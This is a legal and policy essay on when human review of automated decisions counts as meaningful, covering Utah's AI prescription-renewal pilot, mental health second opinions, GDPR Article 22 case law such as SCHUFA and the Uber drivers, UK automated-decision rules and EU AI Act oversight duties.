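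Patients can still go to court, though Doctronic's terms of service once stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first two provisions for AI renewals and lifting the cap. It reasoned that Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the clinical judgment that normally exposes a doctor to a malpractice claim. The state now says it bars participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to insure against AI-related harm or cover it themselves.

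That makes compensation more likely, but it does not settle who was negligent. A patient suing the named physician would have to show that the physician owed them a duty and breached it. The physician might reply that the protocol was sound and the software misapplied it. The company would be the more obvious defendant, in which case the physician's name gives the patient little more than a point of contact.

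### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without this decision a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

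The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had reviewed the proposal before launch. They saw no reason to suspend the pilot, since a doctor was still reviewing every refill. They added that the Board's role was advisory and suggested that the Board should have deliberated in a public meeting.

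This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not answer the Board's main objection. If the pilot is safe because of the doctor's review, the state needs some other reason to remove that review later. The American College of Physicians made the same distinction when it objected to software approving renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

The state's May memorandum argued, more convincingly, that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results. In most states, including Utah, pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum concedes that little precise national data exists on how carefully doctors review renewals. If its description is right, though, the Board was comparing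 the software with a standard that many doctors don't meet.

But the same memorandum also supports the Board. It notes that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face. It also notes that incomplete records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's software handles. The record of dispensed prescriptions won't show that a patient's kidneys are failing. The office still decided against requiring access to the patient's full medical record, because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider and might lose access to the service. It recommended asking patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and recording the reason if they decline.

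The Board's concerns led to changes. The state has removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, which is in some headache medicines, from Doctronic's list. For blood thinners, the memorandum proposed regular visits to a physician, current laboratory results, and questions about bleeding before every refill. The office has also set up a working group with the Board.

Doctronic's founders replied that the existing system was more dangerous. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* quotes their figure of 125,000 American deaths a year from people not taking their medicine. That total overstates what faster renewals could prevent. One of the founders later attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions filled, a share that includes people who can't afford their medicine.

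### What five months of results can show

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic reported disagreements between the software and doctors, and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

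In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reported the data.

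A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually disagreed with the request for more information. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This second figure is biased in the software's favor, because the second physician reviewed only the objections and so could only raise the approval rate. To correct for this, the company would also have to send a random sample of approvals to a second physician.

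The choice of figure affects promotion, because 91 percent would fail both Legion's threshold and Nolla's, while 97 percent would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. An agreement rate is little use as a condition unless the contract specifies whose agreement counts and what happens when two doctors disagree.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new heart problem, the physician might miss it too and agree with the software's recommendation.

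The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as with each other. That is encouraging, since software can't agree with every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. But doctors who only skim the same summary may also agree often, so the agreement rate doesn't by itself show that anyone reviewed the cases carefully.

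The software referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician. In 31 percent of those referrals, the physician thought it had been too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic says it can adjust the software to approve more renewals. If it does, the earlier agreement rate will no longer apply, because the extra approvals will come from cases the software previously referred to physicians.

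Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic's doctors were still approving every renewal, so these results can't yet show how the software performs without a doctor checking it beforehand. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its software's recommendations before the pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether federal law allows only a licensed human to write the initial prescription, a question that can't be settled by an agreement rate.

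### Medicine for a patient who refuses

A patient in Utah who distrusts the software can ask for a doctor or go elsewhere, but a patient detained in England or Wales may have no such choice. The clinician in charge can usually give medicine without consent, though section 58 of the Mental Health Act 1983 adds a safeguard three months after the patient first received it during that period of detention.

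After that, except in urgent cases, treatment requires either the patient's consent or a certificate from a second-opinion doctor. In England, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services, appoints these doctors. The second-opinion doctor cannot be the clinician in charge of the patient's treatment, and must certify that the patient either lacks capacity to consent or has not consented, and that it is appropriate to give the treatment.

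Before signing, the second-opinion doctor must consult two people who have been professionally involved in the patient's treatment. One must be a nurse, and the other cannot be a nurse or a doctor and is often a social worker, psychologist or occupational therapist. Section 119 also allows the second-opinion doctor to interview and examine the patient in private and to inspect the records.

The Mental Health Act 2025 will shorten the three months to two. It will also require a second-opinion doctor to certify a "compelling reason" before a clinician gives medicine to a patient who has capacity and refuses it, or who refused it in a valid advance decision. This safeguard will apply without the two-month wait. Treating clinicians will have to work through a checklist that includes the alternatives and the patient's wishes. These changes are not yet in force.

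### Wilkinson and Wooder: an independent view, with reasons

Mr Wilkinson, a patient in his late sixties at Broadmoor high-security psychiatric hospital, resisted antipsychotic medicine. His clinician wanted to give it by force, and a second-opinion doctor certified the treatment. A psychiatrist instructed by Wilkinson's lawyers disagreed with both doctors about his diagnosis, his capacity and whether it was wise to force treatment on a man with a heart condition.

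In *Wilkinson* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that the patient could have all three doctors cross-examined, and that the court had to decide for itself whether forced treatment would breach his human rights, not just whether a reasonable doctor could have made the hospital's decision. The Court of Appeal later discouraged routine requests for oral evidence, so most second-opinion doctors will never face cross-examination, but they still have to be able to withstand it.

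Lord Justice Simon Brown also said that the second-opinion doctor may give weight to the treating clinician's views, since the clinician knows the patient best, but must still form an independent judgment about whether the patient should have the treatment. He wanted a "less deferential approach" than appeared to be normal if the doctor's certificates were to carry weight in disputed cases.

A treatment can be defensible without being right for the patient. Suppose most psychiatrists would accept either of two medicines, and the treating clinician has chosen the one more likely to affect the patient's heart. A deferential doctor would certify that choice because it falls within the range of accepted practice, but under *Wilkinson* the doctor has to ask whether this patient should have that medicine.

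In *Wooder* (2002), a detained patient wanted to know why a second-opinion doctor had certified medicine that the patient refused. The Court of Appeal held that a doctor who certifies treatment against a competent patient's will must give written reasons. The patient must receive these reasons unless disclosure would be likely to cause serious harm to the patient's or someone else's health. The judges thought fairness required this because forced medication invades a person's body and autonomy. The Act's Code of Practice adds that the reasons need not be exhaustive.

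The duty to give reasons also reinforces *Wilkinson*, because a doctor who has only checked that the plan is reasonable will have trouble explaining why it outweighs this patient's objections.

### X v Finland: someone outside the hospital

After a court-ordered psychiatric examination in a criminal case, a hospital confined X, a Finnish doctor, and medicated X by force. In *X v Finland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found two violations of the Convention.

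The first concerned her continued confinement. Doctors at the hospital holding her decided whether to continue it, without an independent psychiatrist's opinion, and she could not start a review herself. The second concerned the medication. Finnish law treated the order confining her as automatic permission to medicate her by force. She could not ask a court to stop the medication or to rule on whether it was lawful or proportionate. The Strasbourg judges held that the law gave her too little protection against arbitrary treatment.

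English law does better on both points, because it requires a second-opinion doctor and lets the patient seek judicial review. But for the first three months, a patient who refuses medicine has only judicial review, which is difficult to seek from a locked ward. The new "compelling reason" certificate will narrow that gap.

### A certificate that follows an AI recommendation

Suppose software recommends a monthly antipsychotic injection for a man who has capacity and refuses it, and his clinician agrees with the recommendation. The second-opinion doctor is given the recommendation, a summary of the patient's notes and a draft certificate, all produced by the same software. The three cases make it fairly clear what the second-opinion doctor must do, although none of them involved software.

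*Wilkinson* does not forbid the doctor to read the software's recommendation. But the recommendation can hardly deserve more deference than the view of the clinician who has treated the man for months, and even that view does not replace the doctor's own. A doctor who asks only whether the recommendation is reasonable makes the mistake that Simon Brown criticised.

The shared system also threatens the independence of the second opinion in a way the judges did not have to consider. Suppose each doctor, reading the full record, has a 10 percent chance of missing an old note about a dangerous reaction. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in 1 percent of cases. If both rely on a summary that leaves the note out 10 percent of the time, both will miss it in at least 10 percent. The second signature then adds little protection for the patient. The obvious remedy is the doctor's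 right to inspect the records.

The doctor must also speak to the nurse and the other professional. Reading a summary of what they wrote is not a consultation, because the doctor can't ask them questions, such as whether the man was more frightened of the needle than of the medicine. If he was, the doctor might suggest tablets.

The software could draft the reasons that *Wooder* requires, but they have to be the doctor's reasons. A paragraph about relapse would mislead the patient if the doctor was actually persuaded by an 83 percent predicted response to the injection. If the prediction mattered, the doctor should say so and explain why it applies to this man. Otherwise the patient can't point out, for example, that he stopped responding to a similar drug five years ago. A doctor who can't explain the prediction would also make a poor witness if the case went to court.

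*X v Finland* requires a route to a court, and the independent opinion the judges had in mind was a psychiatrist's. A hospital therefore could not satisfy the ruling by buying a second AI system from another company to check the first. Section 58 in any case requires a registered medical practitioner to sign.

Software can be used more freely after the second-opinion doctor has signed the certificate. Certificates commonly authorise a class of medicine up to a maximum dose, so the treating clinician can adjust the dose without a new certificate. Software could suggest those adjustments, as long as the clinician directs the treatment and stays within the limits. If it recommends a medicine that the certificate does not cover, the second-opinion doctor has to review the treatment again.

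## When human involvement counts as meaningful in data protection law

The duty in *Wilkinson* to form an independent view applies only to one kind of doctor signing one kind of certificate. Data protection law has a more general test, which applies whether or not a statute names a decision-maker. Under that test, a decision is not solely automated if a human took enough part in it. A set of special protections covers only solely automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to put a human into the process.

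### Article 22 and the incentive to add a human

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR protects people from solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the European Union called this a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

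The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A hospital that wanted software to decide whether to detain patients would in practice need such a law, since a patient facing detention has no contract to perform and is hardly free to refuse consent. According to the judges, the law would have to include safeguards, at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's own view and to challenge the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive information. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of the automated decision.

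These requirements depend on the word "solely" in Article 22. Suppose an agency's software issues 10,000 penalty notices a month. The agency could look for a law that authorises this and set up a way for people to contest the notices, or it could pay someone to approve each one. At 20 seconds per notice, the approvals would take about 56 hours a month, less than half of one clerk's working time. If they counted as human involvement, the agency would avoid Article 22.

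The European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in joint guidance adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under it, organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from the software's result lacks authority. An experienced police sergeant who has authority but doesn't know what a score measures may lack competence.

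When human review is good enough to take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the person subject to the decision also loses the right to information about the program's logic. A patient whose doctor thought hard about a risk score may therefore have less right to learn how the software produced it than a patient whose case the software decided alone. The GDPR's general rules on fairness, accuracy and access to data still apply, and the EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems.

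### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

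The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The judges said yes, for three reasons. The term "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and nobody disputed that it was automated. It also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

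The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, where OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

The court's reasoning about a refused loan also matters for anyone who signs a coercive decision, although refusing a loan is not coercive. The judges did not ask how carefully the bank's employees had read the application. If the person who signs draws strongly on another organisation's score, calculating that score can itself be a solely automated decision, even though a person signs afterwards. For example, a company that sells a violence score to psychiatric hospitals might be making automated decisions about patients it has never dealt with if the doctors there almost always follow the score.

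The law is less clear when a hospital calculates the score itself. The judges stressed that OQ's case involved three parties, each of which could say another was responsible. A hospital that both runs the software and detains the patient has the information needed to explain the score, so the gap in protection that worried the judges is smaller.

The judges also gave no figure for "strongly", and a high refusal rate on its own can mislead. If 95 of 100 people with low scores are refused loans, the score may have decided their cases, or most of them may also have had incomes so low that any careful lender would have refused. To tell which, one would have to look at low scorers whose applications were otherwise good. The Wiesbaden court had done something like this when it observed, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, that banks refused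 consumer loans after a poor score even when the investment otherwise seemed worthwhile.

Genicot (2023), in *To Score Is to Decide*, welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and not when another treats it as one factor among several. The scoring company has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the result. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision. That would be simpler, but for coercive decisions the same rule would also cover a score that a doctor looked at and rejected.

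### Proving that the score was decisive

The Court of Justice left national courts to determine how much a score had mattered. OQ won in Wiesbaden on 19 December 2025, more than seven years after her complaint. IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, reports that the court found SCHUFA's explanation too general and told the regulator to take action. SCHUFA had to describe its procedure specifically enough for OQ to understand which of her data it had used, and how. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* recounts that the regulator had earlier accepted SCHUFA's argument that revealing the weights would harm its business.

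German courts disagreed about how other claimants had to show that a score had decided their case. A court in Leipzig thought an abstract risk was enough. LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a business which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless the scoring company shows otherwise. Higher courts were stricter. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, required a claimant to show specifically that a decision in his own case had rested at least largely on the score.

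That is difficult for someone who cannot see how the bank reached its decision. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a middle position in a case about a man whose SCHUFA scores had varied between about 2 and 22 percent in response to enquiries from the same bank. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, explains that the man must have suffered an actual disadvantage, but need not prove what happened inside the bank. If SCHUFA sent a score and the bank made an adverse decision around the same time, a court will presume that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut that presumption.

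SCHUFA also argued that the bank must have made its own decision, because banks have a statutory duty to assess creditworthiness independently. Signatories in other fields are likely to make the same argument. The Federal Court replied that such a duty does not show how much weight the score carried in practice. Likewise, a doctor's or police officer's legal duty to exercise independent judgment must be poor evidence that they exercised it.

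ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court sent the man's case and three similar ones back to Dresden for a new hearing. If the court there finds that there was an automated decision, SCHUFA will have to explain how it rated and weighted each type of data and why the scores differed so much. It will not have to provide a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

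In a ruling that June, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), had also required an actual decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the lower court had found that a poor score could mean customers were automatically refused the option to pay later. But the lower court had not established whether this man had been refused in that way, so its ruling could not stand.

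Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares the German presumption to lightning and thunder: if a refusal closely follows a score, one assumes the score caused it. She welcomes that part of the ruling but objects that people can look inside the system only after it has harmed them. Her objection has more force for detention than for credit, because a patient who learns about a faulty score after three weeks on a locked ward cannot get that time back.

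The presumption would also help detained people less than it helps borrowers. Someone in custody can easily prove an adverse decision but may not know that a score existed, and a court can't presume that a score was decisive until somebody discloses that there was one.

Germany's new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. PayTechLaw describes the proposal as a way to give scoring companies the legal authority that Article 22 requires. Future disputes may therefore focus more on whether the safeguards are good enough than on whether a score is a decision.

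### The Uber drivers and their symbolic reviewers

In *SCHUFA* the human worked for another organisation, whereas in a Dutch case Uber argued that its own employees had reviewed its software's findings. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the messages to three of the four drivers gave no details of what they had supposedly done, and Uber called the decisions final.

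On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers in one of three linked judgments about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of barristers, reports that the court found the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated.

The lower court had accepted the same human reviews as sufficient. Courts applying the same law to the same company can therefore disagree about whether a review was real, so an organisation that wants its reviews to count needs evidence of what the reviewers did, not just a chart showing that every case passes through a human team.

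WageIndicator also notes that there was no personal contact with the drivers. Article 22 does not require a reviewer to speak to the person, and a reviewer can assess some decisions well on paper. But fraud usually depends on what someone intended. If software flags a driver because his phone appeared to jump five miles in a minute, he may have faked his location or his phone may be faulty. A reviewer who sees only the same location data as the software has little chance of telling which.

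Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information explaining the decisions. Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). These penalties were for disobeying a court order, so they don't show what the penalty for an empty review alone would be.

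### The UK rules since February 2026

Until 5 February 2026, the UK had its own copy of Article 22 and a similar prohibition for the police. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced both. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR now cover most organisations, including hospitals, and sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 cover the police and other law enforcement bodies.

Both sets of rules define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The old law left "solely" undefined, so an organisation could try to argue that any click by an employee was enough, but this definition rules out that argument.

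The old section 49 prohibited a police force from making a significant decision by solely automated means unless a law required or authorised the decision. A force may now generally make such decisions if it has safeguards that inform people about them and enable people to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The prohibition still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, or biometric data that identifies someone. If a significant decision is based even partly on such data, a police force can make it by solely automated means only if the person has explicitly consented or a law requires or authorises the decision. The UK GDPR places similar restrictions on hospitals, and a decision that relies on legal authority must also meet a condition of substantial public interest. Psychiatric records are health data, so the more permissive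 general rule matters less on a psychiatric ward than at an agency that uses ordinary financial records to impose penalties.

Anyone assessing human involvement must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act sets no threshold and does not say that heavy profiling rules out meaningful involvement. Profiling matters because it can increase the attention that a meaningful review requires. If a camera records a car at 47 miles per hour in a 30 zone, an officer can check the photograph and the speed in half a minute and understand everything that matters. If a program gives someone a fraud score of 83 based on 200 facts, half a minute is barely enough to read the facts, so a review that short could fail to be meaningful for a penalty based on the score.

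Section 50C exempts a force from providing the four safeguards if the exemption is required for a listed reason, such as avoiding prejudice to a criminal investigation or protecting public security. The force must instead reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. It can therefore use software alone to make the initial decision and involve a human only later, without telling the person affected.

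This exemption removes the safeguards in section 50C but not the restriction on sensitive data in section 50B, so a solely automated decision based on a face recognition match would still need consent or legal authority. The force must also need the exemption for one of the listed reasons, which do not include saving staff time.

Section 50D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying that certain kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to rule out approvals given in bulk, or to declare that a quick confirmation is enough. In the second case, a court might have to treat as meaningful an approval it would otherwise have called symbolic.

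### The Information Commissioner's draft criteria

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has proposed a more detailed test. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
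- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO published this draft on 31 March 2026, so an organisation should check for a final text before relying on the details. The draft covers the UK GDPR, not the separate rules for the police. But the definition in section 50A uses the same words, so the criteria are a sensible guide to both.

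Reviewers should apply the criteria to every decision, which is why the ICO rejects spot checks. If a supervisor examines 50 of 1,000 decisions, the other 950 have had no human involvement. Spot checks may still be a good way to find faults in the software, and might even prevent more errors than 1,000 hurried approvals would, but they don't change the legal status of the 950 decisions nobody examined.

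A force might try to save time by sending officers only the cases where the software is uncertain. The confident predictions would then be solely automated, because no officer would review them. *Unequal Uncertainty* adds that uncertain predictions tend to cluster in under-represented groups, so a system that sorts cases by uncertainty can give different groups different procedures.

The human must also become involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed. Designing the software does not count as involvement, because the designer is not considering anyone's case. Typing in the data does not count either if the software then makes the decision. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human was involved.

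In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. This ordinary review counts as meaningful involvement. The manager does not have to disagree with the system or redo the assessment from the beginning.

Authority and training are the easiest criteria to document, because an organisation can point to a job description and a course certificate, but they reveal the least about a particular case. Training may also not have the intended effect. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites studies in which people given an explanation of a model's output became more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. An officer who understands how a program works may trust it more without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

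### A custody sergeant decides on bail

Suppose police in England charge a man with burglary. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the custody officer must release him, with or without bail, unless there is a ground for detention, such as a reasonable belief that it is necessary to prevent another offence. The force's software rates his risk of reoffending as high, based on his arrest history, and fills in the form to keep him in custody until a court hearing the next day. A sergeant has to confirm the detention.

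The decision is clearly significant, because the detainee will spend the night in a cell. The software produced the recommendation entirely by profiling, so the sergeant's own contribution needs close attention.

If the sergeant confirms the form after 15 seconds, she meets some of the criteria. She has the authority to release him and could have changed the outcome, and she may have attended a course on the software. But she has not assessed the decision or considered the facts behind it. The decision would probably count as solely automated, even though she confirmed it.

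Now suppose she opens the record and sees that four of the six arrests behind the score ended without a charge. She asks the man where he will stay, and he names a hostel that she knows closed last year. She gives the arrests less weight than the software did, but still concludes that he is likely to burgle again if released, because he has twice done so on bail. He spends the night in a cell either way, but her involvement is meaningful because the record and his answer could have led her to release him.

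The sergeant doesn't need to recalculate the score to meet the criteria, but she should know roughly what it measures. If "high" means that 40 percent of similar people were arrested again within two years, the score is weak evidence about what this man will do before tomorrow's hearing. If she treats it as a forecast for the night, she has misunderstood it, however long she spends on the file.

If she leaves the review until the morning because she is busy, it comes too late under the ICO's draft. The force could try to rely on the exemption for later reconsideration, but would struggle to explain why the exemption was required. The man is standing at the custody desk and already knows that the police suspect him, so telling him about the automated decision would hardly prejudice the investigation.

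The exemption would not let a program make the decision, because the 1984 Act gives it to the custody officer and nothing in the data protection rules changes that. Even if a force fully complied with section 50C, the sergeant would still need to reach her own conclusion before it kept the man overnight.

### The EU rule for police forces

In the EU, a police force making the same decision would come under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which member states implement through their own legislation. Article 11 is closer to the UK's old law than to its new one.

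| | EU: Article 11 | UK: sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited unless a law authorises it | Generally allowed with safeguards |
| Minimum safeguards | The authorising law must provide them, including a right to human intervention | The force must provide information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest |
| Sensitive data | Prohibited unless suitable safeguards are in place | Prohibited without explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision |
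| Later human review in place of the safeguards | No such exemption in Article 11 | Allowed for listed reasons |

The UK's list of safeguards is longer, so a person who receives all four may be better off than someone with only the European minimum. The larger difference is that Article 11 requires a legislature to authorise the automated decision and set out the safeguards before the police can use it, while a UK force can often start by writing its own procedures.

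The provisions also differ on legal authority. Article 11 requires a law that authorises this kind of automated decision and contains safeguards, whereas Section 50B requires only that the decision be required or authorised by law. A force might argue that a general power to make the decision is enough, even if Parliament never considered that software might exercise it. A court could reject that argument, particularly where liberty is at stake, but the argument is harder to make under Article 11.

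Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Sections 50A to 50D contain no such rule, so a person in the UK would have to rely on other law, such as the Equality Act 2010.

The Directive does not define meaningful involvement either. Like Article 22, it uses the word "solely", so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* may well extend to it. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice ruled after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

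### Whether the UK change weakens protection

Digital rights campaigners complained that the reform turned a prohibition into a permission and gave a minister too much control over what counts as human involvement. The government argued that the old rules were unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation that could improve their services. It said the safeguards would protect the people affected.

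The government had a reasonable case on clarity. A definition that requires meaningful involvement is better than the bare word "solely", and the duty to consider profiling focuses attention on the decisions that are hardest to review. The police exemption also has a practical justification, because the old section 50 required a force to notify people in writing of a solely automated decision, which could warn a suspect that the police were watching.

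Still, the government could have clarified the definition without changing the starting point. It could also have let the police delay notification while still requiring legal authority. Clearer wording therefore does little to justify the more permissive rule, which needs a separate argument that more police automation would be worth the risk.

How much protection people lose depends on what other law applies. For bail, arrest or detention under the Mental Health Act, the relevant statute already requires a particular person to reach a view. The reform matters more for decisions that no statute assigns to a particular person. For example, a program might put a driver's car on a list to be stopped because his journeys resemble a drug courier's. Under the old law, the police force needed legal authority to let the program decide by itself. Now it may only have to provide the safeguards, or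 have the decision reviewed later if telling the driver would prejudice an investigation.

If an officer reviews the entry within an hour, before any patrol has seen the car, the driver may suffer little harm. But if "as soon as reasonably practicable" means three days in a busy force, police may have stopped and questioned him twice by then. The reviewer can remove him from the list, but he may never learn he was on it, and so would have no reason to complain.

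## Overseeing high-risk AI and passenger screening under EU law

An organisation can avoid the special data protection rules on automated decisions by having someone properly review each case, but this doesn't exempt it from the EU's AI Act. The Act regulates the system as well as its use, and it covers a high-risk system even if a judge or police officer makes every decision personally.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Suppose a police officer in an EU country spends 20 minutes on a bail decision and reaches her own view, but the software shows her only a score, without explaining what it measures or when it is unreliable. Her decision probably isn't solely automated, yet the software falls short of Article 14. If the software had explained both and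 she had confirmed its recommendation in five seconds, its maker might have complied with Article 14 even though nobody had considered the case.

Baum and Laux accept that one person may both give a required approval and oversee the system, but they treat the combination as a problem designers must solve. An officer who has just approved 40 recommendations in a row will find it hard to notice that she has stopped checking them. Someone else could audit her decisions every week and have the system corrected, but that correction would come too late for the people the system had already misjudged.

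### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. It must also supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

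The Act does not divide the five abilities between provider and deployer, and most of them need work from both.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. If the provider tested a reoffending score only on men, it must tell the deployer, who then needs an officer who keeps this in mind when using the score for a woman.

To help the officer stay aware of automation bias, the provider could design the screen so that she records her own assessment before the recommendation appears. The deployer has to train her and give her enough time to make that assessment.

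**Interpreting the output.** A face recognition score of 0.91 may measure how similar two images are, which is different from a 91 percent chance that they show the same person. The provider should explain this on the screen, and the deployer should assign someone who understands the difference.

**Disregarding or overriding the output.** The provider has to include a way to reject a recommendation, but the deployer largely determines whether anyone uses it. If officers must write a page of reasons only when they disagree, their authority to disagree will have little practical effect.

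**Stopping the system.** The provider builds in a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For a bail tool, a safe state might mean that every case goes to an officer without a recommendation. A police force that no longer has enough officers to handle those cases will be reluctant to press the button.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened a related training duty in July 2026. Organisations must support their staff's general knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation leaves Article 26 unchanged, so the people who oversee a high-risk system must still be competent to do so.

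### Which police, border and court systems are high-risk

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. For the police, Statewatch's *Annex I* lists systems that:

- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- work as lie detectors;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend;
- profile people while police detect, investigate or prosecute crime.

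The migration list covers lie detectors and systems that assess the risk a traveller poses, help decide asylum or visa applications, or detect or identify people at borders. In the courts, a system is high-risk if it helps judges research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. Annex III also covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person's face. A separate provision bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

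A system stays on these lists even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of a system that scores young suspects in police detention on their risk of reoffending. Officers consider other information and make the decision themselves, but the system is still high-risk. Scores that inform parole decisions or that criminal courts use are also high-risk.

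Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile anyone. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't claim this exemption by relying on a human reviewer who has no real power to overturn the output.

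The exemption still seems too broad for software that prepares files. The European Commission would apply it to a program that collects and pre-sorts convictions and probation reports for an officer. Its *Migration, asylum and border control management* also exempts software that writes neutral summaries of interviews, as long as it doesn't suggest outcomes or add anything the applicant didn't say. The oversight rules may therefore not cover software that determines what an officer knows about the case, even though she can't correct for the omission if a summary leaves out a threat or an alibi.

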